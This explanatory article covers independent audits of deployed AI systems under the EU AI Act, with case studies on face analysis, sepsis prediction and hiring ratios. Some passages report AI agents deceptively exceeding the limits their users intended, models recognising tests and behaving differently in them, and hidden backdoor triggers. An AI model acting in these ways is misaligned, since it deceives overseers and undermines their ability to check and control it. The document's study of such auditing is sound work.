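# Independent audits of AI systems and provider cooperation with regulators after market entry

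## What an audit after release is, and who takes part

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned conclusion about whether those criteria are met. Once a system is on the market, an audit can establish whether it works as its maker claims, whether it harms the people it affects, and whether the maker follows the law. The audit is independent if the auditor is neither the maker nor under the maker's control.

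European Union law sets out such checks in unusual detail. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and places its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or emergency triage, and systems that form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their own systems.

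Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, contains the legal definitions. The provider is the person or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. The deployer is the person or body, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses a system under its own authority.

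### Audits and their neighbours

The word "audit" is rare in the Act, but Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, read the Commission's original proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, "albeit in other words". They define auditing as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with relevant principles, regulations or norms. The entity may be a person, a unit of an organisation or a piece of software. They include all three because some of the Act's requirements concern how a company works, while others concern what its product does. They also say an audit needs a baseline set in advance, which distinguishes it from a company's publication of a code of conduct.

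Nearly every check in the Act counts as an audit under a definition that broad. The definition helps show what the checks have in common, but working out who must do what requires finer distinctions.

Evaluation is the narrowest of the activities related to auditing. It measures how a model or system performs, such as how often it is right or how much its error rates differ between men and women. Auditors use evaluations as evidence, but they must also judge the results against a criterion. If a tool is 91% accurate, for example, they need to know how accurate it had to be before they can report a finding.

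Before placing a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment resembles an audit, and an outside body sometimes carries it out, but for most of the listed uses Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own work without outside involvement. A conformity mark on a CV-screening tool will therefore be based only on the provider's own assessment, at least until a regulator examines it.

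A regulator's inspection differs from an audit mainly in its legal force. Inspectors can demand documents and order a company to change or withdraw a product, while an auditor without these powers can only report. An inspection may also start from a suspicion about one defect instead of a full list of criteria.

Post-market monitoring is the provider's own collection and review of data on how its system performs in use. It is continuous, whereas an audit normally covers a fixed period or version, and it produces many of the records that auditors later read. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose combining the two by treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor continuously estimates the risk that a deployed system is breaking a stated constraint on, for example, fairness or safety. This could reveal a decline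 that a yearly audit can miss for eleven months. But the audit is no longer independent if the provider's own staff run the monitor.

### Who audits, and what each party can see

Providers audit themselves, customers audit their suppliers, and outsiders with no part in the sale also audit both. Auditors in other industries call these first-party, second-party and third-party audits.

Self-audits have the best access but the least credibility. Customers usually get the right to audit through a contract. A hospital buying software, for example, might insist on being able to test it on past patient records and question the supplier's engineers. The hospital's audit is independent in the sense that the provider doesn't control the hospital, but the hospital still has a stake in the result. Before the purchase it wants to find faults, and after two years of use it may prefer not to. This is why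 customer audits are kept separate from audits by a party that has nothing to gain either way.

Access to the system also varies. Black-box access means seeing only a system's inputs and outputs, and white-box access means also seeing its internal workings. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, a company's internal teams typically have white-box access, while researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have black-box access. Trusted outside auditors and regulators have access somewhere in between, though regulators sometimes have white-box access. The law can give some of these parties more access than is typical.

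| Party | Part it plays | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Builds the system and answers for its compliance | Code, training data, test results and complaints, but often little of what happens to people afterwards |
| Deployer | Uses the system in its own work | Its own inputs, the outputs, the logs it controls and the consequences for patients, applicants or customers |
| Notified body | Carries out third-party conformity assessments, under an official designation | The provider's technical documentation and quality management |
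| Market surveillance authority | National regulator that checks products and AI systems already on the market | Documentation and data sets on request, and source code under strict conditions |
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems | Model providers' documentation and, for an evaluation, the model itself |
| Outside researcher | Tests systems without an official role | Inputs and outputs, unless the provider or deployer agrees to more |
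| Affected person | Lives with the result, and may complain | His or her own case |

Several bodies share enforcement of the Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, it also has sole charge of many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its language model, and of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise most other systems, including AI in regulated products, even where one company made both the model and the product.

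### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

A test before release examines one version of a system, using selected data in a controlled setting. The version, the data and the setting can all change on the first day of use.

After release, the data may be the first thing to change, as when a model trained on one region's patients is used in another region, or a new illness arrives. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, which can feed back into the system and amplify an initially small bias. Users also find purposes that nobody tested. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had led it into posting abuse. The model is also only one part of the system that a hospital or bank runs, so a fault in the data feed or in the link to another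 program can produce a wrong result even if the model passed every test.

Companies can also game tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the same paper cites, had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so only measurements on the road could expose the cheating.

Providers also retrain models, adjust thresholds and replace components, sometimes every few weeks, so a certificate for one version proves little about a later one. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

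Some harms can be seen only by comparing many cases. COMPAS is a tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared its predictions for thousands of defendants with what they later did, and argued that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. No defendant could have seen this from his own score. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The dispute was partly about which measure of fairness to apply, so more data from the courts would not have settled it.

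In their position paper, Vadlamani and his co-authors argue from examples and do not estimate how often deployed systems fail in these ways. The examples show that a good result before release can stop being true, but they give little evidence of how soon or how often that happens, and a sensible audit timetable would depend on both.

### When the EU rules apply

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). The law's main effect on audits is to delay them. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for older models and systems, from the amended Act.

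| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses (Annex III of the Act) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
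| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The law already applies to general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models had to meet their obligations during the year to August 2026, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The AI Office can now ask for documents, evaluate a model and request corrective measures.

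Nothing comparable is in force for high-risk systems. The amendment postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so on a plain reading, the Act's other duties for these systems, including monitoring and incident reporting, do not apply before the new dates. Other laws still apply in the meantime, most importantly the EU's medical device rules.

The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before their compliance date, until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A provider that starts selling a product in July 2028 and doesn't significantly change its design could stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

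### One triage tool, from certificate to complaint

Suppose a company sells software to hospital emergency departments. The software reads a patient's symptoms and vital signs and proposes how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The company places it on the market in autumn 2028, after the last of the main dates.

Which checks it faces depends on what kind of product it is. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which are not binding, divide triage tools in two. If the tool is a medical device and the device rules require an outside assessment, it follows the route for regulated products. Otherwise it is a listed use, like a tool that puts patients in order without assessing them clinically, and its provider certifies it alone. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer whom Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying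 high-risk systems under the AI Act*, interviewed, puts the threshold for devices at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes. This tool does assess patients, so assume that it is in Class IIa. (A pending reform of the device rules may move some of the AI requirements into device law before 2028.)

For certification, the provider compiles the technical documentation, including a plan for monitoring the tool in use. A notified body examines the tool against the device rules and the AI Act in a single procedure. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. After that, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management.

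The hospital that uses the tool is the deployer. It must put competent staff in charge of oversight, monitor the tool's performance and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it negotiated a right to audit, it can also run the tool on last winter's patients and compare the urgency the tool proposes with what the doctors found.

**Update.** In March 2029 the provider retrains the model on records from more hospitals. The new version places fewer patients in the top category, which relieves crowded departments. The tool needs no new certificate if the provider planned this change and the first assessment covered it. Otherwise, it needs a new conformity assessment if the change affects compliance or the tool's purpose. The provider is the first to judge which rule applies, and the hospital may see little more than a new version number.

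**Complaint.** By October, nurses suspect that older patients with abdominal pain are waiting longer than they used to. The hospital should tell the provider. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must also suspend use and tell the market surveillance authority, which for a medical device is normally the national device regulator. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, such as a patient's daughter, can also complain to the authority directly. The authority can ask the provider for its documentation and test data on both versions.

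If the tool runs on another company's language model, the regulator may be unable to get the information it needs about that model. It can then ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. An outside researcher could compare waiting times before and after March, but only if the hospital agreed to share its records.

The daughter knows only what happened in the waiting room that afternoon. To reach a finding about older patients in general, an auditor needs the tool's decisions from before and after the update. If the hospital kept its logs only for the six-month minimum, the records of the earlier decisions may already be gone.

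## What an audit of a deployed system should examine

The nurses in the triage example suspect that older patients with abdominal pain have waited longer since the update. The retrained model may rank those patients too low. Or the model may be sound, but the software around it may be losing blood pressure readings from the monitor. Staff may now accept suggestions they used to overrule, or the department may be short of doctors. The provider may also have seen the problem in its own tests and released the update anyway. An auditor who tests only the model can confirm or rule out a bad ranking, but can't check the other possibilities.

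An audit can therefore examine any of five things: the model, the whole product with its safeguards, the product's use in one place, its effects on people, or the organisation behind it. Vadlamani and colleagues follow a report from the US standards institute NIST in listing six areas: how well a system does its task, its infrastructure, how people work with it, its resistance to misuse and attack, its compliance with the law, and its large-scale impact. They concede that nobody has good benchmarks for how people work with a system, and that it is unclear where to start.

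### The model and the product around it

An auditor usually runs a fixed set of test cases through a model and compares its answers with the correct ones. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and their results can be compared between companies and over time.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and counted the errors separately by gender and skin type. IBM's product misjudged 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. They named the companies when they published the results.

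In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products on the same photographs in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
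| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini attribute this to the public criticism, which is plausible, given how quickly the companies acted and how much the worst figures improved. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because those two weren't in the first audit and may have been improving as well. A company can also tune its product to photographs it knows an auditor will reuse.

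Amazon disputed the findings. It said that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, and that police should use its matching product only at a high confidence setting. In June 2020 IBM left the general facial recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both decisions came during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were only part of the reason. Amazon's objection does point to a real limit of this kind of test, because a court can't tell from gender errors on official portraits how often a police force arrests the wrong person.

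Besides its model, a finished product such as a chatbot has standing instructions, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, a search tool, and rules that send some questions to a cheaper model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a company can change the risk considerably by relaxing a filter or switching on a new tool, without touching the model. They call this configuration drift. The auditor therefore has to establish that customers receive the version being tested, and that they will keep receiving it long enough for the conclusion to be useful.

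A system can also be unsafe even if its parts seem safe on their own. In Brundage and colleagues' example, a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still help cause harm inside an agent, a program that carries out a long series of steps with other software. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. Testing the model alone would misjudge the risk in both cases.

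An audit should check safeguards separately, because a company may not notice when one stops working. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) connects the disclosure to a worse rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. Testing whether a filter recognises dangerous requests would not reveal a gap like this if the filter worked well whenever it ran, so the auditor would also need records of ordinary operation.

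A filter that passes every test can still fail many times in use. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 dangerous requests to a chatbot and the filter stops every one. If the filter's true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the auditor can rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.1% with 95% confidence. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of tests. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10 million such requests would produce about 10,000 failures. To rule out rates that would produce more than about ten, the auditor would need about three million tests without an error.

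The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of the real ones, which they rarely are, because attackers keep looking for wordings that nobody has tried. But if the auditor has chosen unusually hard requests, the failure rate in normal use may be far below 0.1%.

### Use in one place

A system that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients, equipment and staff habits. To check how well it works locally, an auditor compares its outputs with what later happened to the people concerned. The auditor also observes how staff use it, for instance how often nurses overrule a triage tool and whether they are right to.

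The best-known audit of this kind examined the Epic Sepsis Model, which continually scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, built the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

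*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

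The researchers set the alert threshold at a score within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient who later developed sepsis, so doctors and nurses would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not already given them timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

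The result depended partly on the researchers' choice to count only scores from before the sepsis began. When they included scores from the next three hours, the area under the curve rose to 0.80, close to Epic's own figure. But a warning that comes after the illness has started is much less useful to a doctor. Epic's and Michigan's figures could both be correct, and a hospital that read only the sales material could not know which one applied to its wards.

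Epic objected that the hospital should have tuned the model before using it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins, and started advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. With that advice, Epic largely accepted the researchers' point about local differences. The study covered one hospital system. It measured predictions rather than patient outcomes, so it couldn't show whether the alerts had saved or harmed anyone.

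With a general-purpose product, "one place" may mean one kind of work. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that teachers writing lesson plans and programmers writing software use the same model in very different ways. An average over all users can hide a serious failure in a small group. They also ask which uses an audit should count, since a system may fail because someone used it in a way no one could reasonably defend. The AI Act's high-risk rules partly address this for the systems they cover by requiring providers, from December 2027 at the earliest, to consider a system's intended purpose and any misuse they could reasonably foresee. Such misuse would surely include a nurse following the triage tool's suggestion without looking at the patient.

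### Effects on people

Some audits start with the people affected and work back to the system. A common measure in recruitment is the selection-rate ratio, which compares the share of applicants a tool selects from one group with the share it selects from another.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 160 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 16%, and the ratio is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. This tool is exactly at the threshold and would have failed, with a ratio of 0.795, if it had selected one fewer woman. New York City requires employers to publish such ratios for automated hiring tools.

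If one applicant can change the verdict, auditors should estimate how much the ratio could vary by chance. The usual method for two independent groups uses the logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of √(0.80/200 + 0.84/160), or about 0.096. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.97 for the ratio.

The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference between men and women. But it extends well to both sides of 0.80, so the auditor can't tell whether the tool would pass the four-fifths rule over a longer period. If a smaller employer selected 50 of 250 men and 40 of 250 women, the ratio would again be 0.80, but the interval would be wider, from about 0.55 to 1.17, and the data would be compatible with no difference at all.

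The ratio of 0.80 describes exactly what happened to these 2,000 applicants, but how the tool treats applicants in general is uncertain. An auditor therefore needs an interval to predict next year's round, but not to judge whether this one was unequal. It makes sense to decide beforehand what happens if the interval includes the threshold, because afterwards the employer and the rejected applicants will each favour the reading that suits them.

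A selection-rate ratio doesn't measure whether the people selected were qualified, so it can look fine even when the tool rejects the best women and selects weaker ones. It also excludes people who didn't apply because of the advertisement's wording. The ratio for women over fifty may be much lower than the ratio for all women. And if recruiters overrule the tool, the ratio at the end of the process may differ a lot from the ratio at the start.

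Measures of fairness can contradict each other. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, journalists claimed the tool was unfair and its developer claimed it was fair. Vadlamani and colleagues report that the auditing software AVOIR could confirm both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. An auditor who chooses the definition after seeing the data can therefore reach nearly any verdict.

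Showing that the system caused the effect is harder still. If older patients waited longer after the March update to the triage tool, the auditor should check waits at hospitals that kept the old version. If waits lengthened there too, the update probably wasn't the cause. Without this comparison, the auditor could mistake the effects of a bad flu season for a software fault.

### The organisation behind the product

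Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of the companies building the most capable AI should examine the whole company, because none of these objects is enough. Their proposal covers developers of "frontier" systems, which are general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. It mostly concerns developers that keep their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private.

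One proposed audit would cover four categories of risk. People may deliberately misuse a system, for instance to carry out cyberattacks. The system may behave in unintended ways, because it is unreliable or pursues the wrong goal. Someone may steal the model or its users' data. Harm may also arise from the way people live with the technology, as when users become addicted to a chatbot or it makes self-harm easier. For each category, the auditor would check the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

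They argue for this breadth mainly because of the risk of what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. Besides configuration drift and unsafe combinations of safe parts, they describe two forms of this error that no test of a single product would reveal.

An audit that examines only a company's public product can miss two problems. The first is portfolio blindness. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything on sale. An auditor may correctly find that the public chatbot is under good control and never learn of the riskier tool that the engineers use. The second is uneven security. A company may protect its public service well and its training computers badly, and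 anyone who steals the weights can then run the model without the filters that made the public version safe. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

One proposal is that auditors examine three things together: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware is the least obvious of these, but if a company can account for all its computing power, an auditor has some assurance that it has not trained or run a large model in secret. A gap in the accounts might mean poor record-keeping or deliberate concealment. Governance covers who decides on a release, who can stop one, and whether staff cut corners. Examining it also helps the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents, since a safety report written under pressure to meet a launch date deserves more suspicion.

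In early 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a first attempt at this kind of assessment. It studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the work as a pilot that covered 16 February to 16 March. The pilot concerned "rogue deployment", roughly the danger that agents might operate inside a company without its knowledge or control. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) charted incidents by how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond the limits its user intended and how deceptive it had been. Outsiders testing the companies' public products would have had little chance of seeing such behaviour.

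### When a narrower audit is enough

A company-wide audit is expensive, and much of it will be irrelevant to many of the people who need an answer. A hospital deciding whether to keep its triage tool, for example, mainly wants to know whether the tool misjudges its patients, and an account of the supplier's chip purchases won't help. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may concentrate on one area, as long as a company's audits together cover everything important. They also accept less thorough work when a wrong conclusion would do less harm. The lightest of their four levels of assurance is an examination of one system, which typically takes a few weeks.

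The older audits are good evidence for this more modest approach. Neither the sepsis researchers nor the face-analysis researchers had access to the developer's records or staff. Each team asked a narrow question and published numbers anyone could understand, and the companies then changed their products. A company-wide review might have taken years to negotiate, and the companies might have refused it.

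Still, these audits found faults, which is easier than establishing that there are none. One well-chosen set of patients was enough to show that the sepsis model performed badly in Michigan. A good result there would not have shown that it performed well in Texas, or that Epic managed its other models properly. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too. This seems right for a general assurance of safety but too strict for a finding of harm. If the triage tool makes older patients wait, the hospital can prove it from its own logs, whoever made the underlying model.

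The breadth of an audit should depend on the conclusion it is meant to support. A narrow result can be enough for a regulator deciding whether to restrict one version of one product, but not for an insurer covering a developer against every kind of catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions under which their findings represent the company, so that readers don't apply a result about one product to all of them. They also warn that auditors tend to favor whatever is easiest to inspect, which is often a tidy set of documents about a low-risk product.

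### Checking a claim and judging against a standard

Brundage and colleagues also distinguish two tasks that audits often mix. One is verifying whether a particular statement is true, and the other is judging a system or company against an outside standard. Suppose the triage tool's provider says the tool recognises 95% of patients who need a doctor at once. An auditor may confirm that figure, but the tool may still be unacceptable if experienced nurses recognise 99%. A provider can also pass every check of its claims by claiming very little.

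Outside standards are often vague. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it gives no number. Providers will have to state the level in the instructions for use. The Commission can already enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but experts have not agreed on what to measure for the gravest risks from these models.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, show both tasks in practice. METR (2026) examined a section of the February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic rated the risk "very low", relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the company had made a factual error by counting one missing answer as a "no". It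 also criticised the reasoning, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. An auditor should publish its reasons along with its verdict, because a reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that METR found the company's evidence inadequate.

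Anthropic's next report covered February to July 2026 and raised its rating for another danger, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. Several are about the models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected. Others are about protection, such as that the company would probably be able to limit the harm from known misalignment. Another is that Anthropic has thought of the important dangers. The company also lists weaknesses in its case, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and behave differently in them.

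For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They could follow the argument and look for gaps, but they could not rerun tests or confirm from that alone that the monitoring worked as Anthropic described. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

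If the risk is low because the safeguards are good, it may stay low for more capable models, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, each more capable model weakens the case that the risk is low. A reader who saw only that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would miss this difference, so an audit report should give the auditor's reasons alongside the verdict.

METR had much more material for a later review of the same report, including a private version and extensive internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The auditor and the company could still disagree about whether the models had met this standard, even though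 Anthropic had set it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that auditing is the right model for this kind of risk. She argues that companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An auditor would therefore have neither a precise claim to check nor an agreed standard to apply. Cotra would prefer outsiders to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about the danger, look for new evidence, and publish as much of it as they can.

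Her objection is strong for loss of control but much weaker for the other audits in this section. The sepsis researchers had a published figure to check and a clear medical outcome to compare it with. The four-fifths rule is crude, but a court can apply it. For the most advanced models, Cotra's approach would at least let outsiders judge an investigator's reasoning. She admits that it has limits. For example, when METR investigated an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, it published its methods but withheld the prompts and code.

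## How much access an auditor needs

The researchers in Michigan could judge the sepsis model without access to Epic's documents or staff. They could not have learned from the model's scores why it missed so many cases, or whether Epic already knew. The access an auditor needs depends on the question, and providers tend to resist giving the access that the hardest questions require.

### Kinds of access

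A black-box auditor works only from inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the result. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

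Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) give these definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and add two more. With "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model's internals through an interface but can't copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers resources beyond the model itself, including source code, training data, documentation, deployment details, the results of the provider's own tests, and help from the developer's engineers.

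After release, the logs are often the most valuable of these, because they record what the system did with real people's cases. The provider doesn't control all of them, so the hospital in the triage example may be able to share its own logs with an auditor even if the provider would rather it didn't.

Black-box access also comes in several versions, described in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). An auditor may get the public product with its filters on, a version with the filters off, or one never trained to refuse harmful requests. Some auditors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An audit of the worst a model could do can be falsely reassuring if it tests only the public product.

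Charnock and colleagues treat time as part of access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model providers can voluntarily sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, sets a minimum of 20 working days for most outside evaluations. Two outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they mainly find obvious problems.

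The timing matters as well as the length. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the incident at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. (Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and sells its services to developers, so it has an interest in wider access.)

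The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access with little extra information for minor updates, grey-box access for models much more capable than their predecessors, and white-box access with full information when the release decision depends on the result. This part of the Code applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models. It doesn't cover hiring or triage tools, and the high-risk rules that will cover them do not apply yet.

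### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues reach their conclusion in six steps:

1. An AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones matter. The auditor can show that a failure exists by finding it, but can't show that none exists.
2. Ordinary tests tend to miss rare failures. One example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase or pattern appears.
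3. Outputs reveal little about causes. The auditor can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a language model's explanation of its own answer often doesn't match the process that produced the answer.
4. Internals allow stronger tests. Gradients can guide a search for inputs that make the model fail, and fine-tuning can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training had only suppressed.
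5. Documents and data help an auditor trace a fault to a decision, and choose tests that the provider has not already run.
6. Providers can give this access at little risk of leaks, by methods that other industries already use.

They conclude that auditors should get more access when closer scrutiny is desirable. This is a weaker claim than the paper's title, since it allows black-box audits where less is at stake. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a superficial audit can do harm by persuading customers and regulators that nobody needs to look further. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same disclosure from evaluators who work inside AI companies.

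The claim about inputs is true, but looking inside a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. To show that the model doesn't do this, a black-box auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't adapt. An auditor with white-box access could train a classifier, a simple sorting program, on the model's activations. If the classifier can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't act on it. This is stronger evidence, but only if the classifier was good enough to detect a difference if there was one. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

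How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. To learn whether a hospital's triage tool ranks older patients with abdominal pain too low, an auditor can send it pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's age, or read the hospital's logs. Access to the weights would add little. To learn why an update changed the ranking, the auditor needs both versions of the tool and the new training data. If the question is whether the provider saw the problem and released the update anyway, the evidence will be in test reports, emails and interviews, not in the weights. An auditor with only black-box access is very unlikely to detect a backdoor, because they would have to find the trigger by luck.

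Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Such access produces evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and lets an auditor repeat tests easily. Their argument seems right, because an auditor who had every document but could not query the system would be checking a description of it. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, because their white-box auditor can also send queries.

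### Measuring what access is worth

Casper and colleagues base their case on a survey of techniques and do not measure how much each extra kind of access improves an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measure this for three simulated audits.

For each audit they built an artificial auditor, which they call a probe. It is a small neural network that receives what an auditor could see and has to produce the audit's answer. They varied three resources:

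- **Access** began with the system's final output. The next step added its raw score or word probabilities. Further steps added its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data** meant the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges, that the probe could learn from.
- **Computing power** meant the size of the probe, counted in adjustable parameters.

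Researchers trained probes for every combination of access level and number of queries, ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, and mapped which combinations worked equally well. If much access with few queries gives the same result as little access with many queries, an auditor can trade one for the other.

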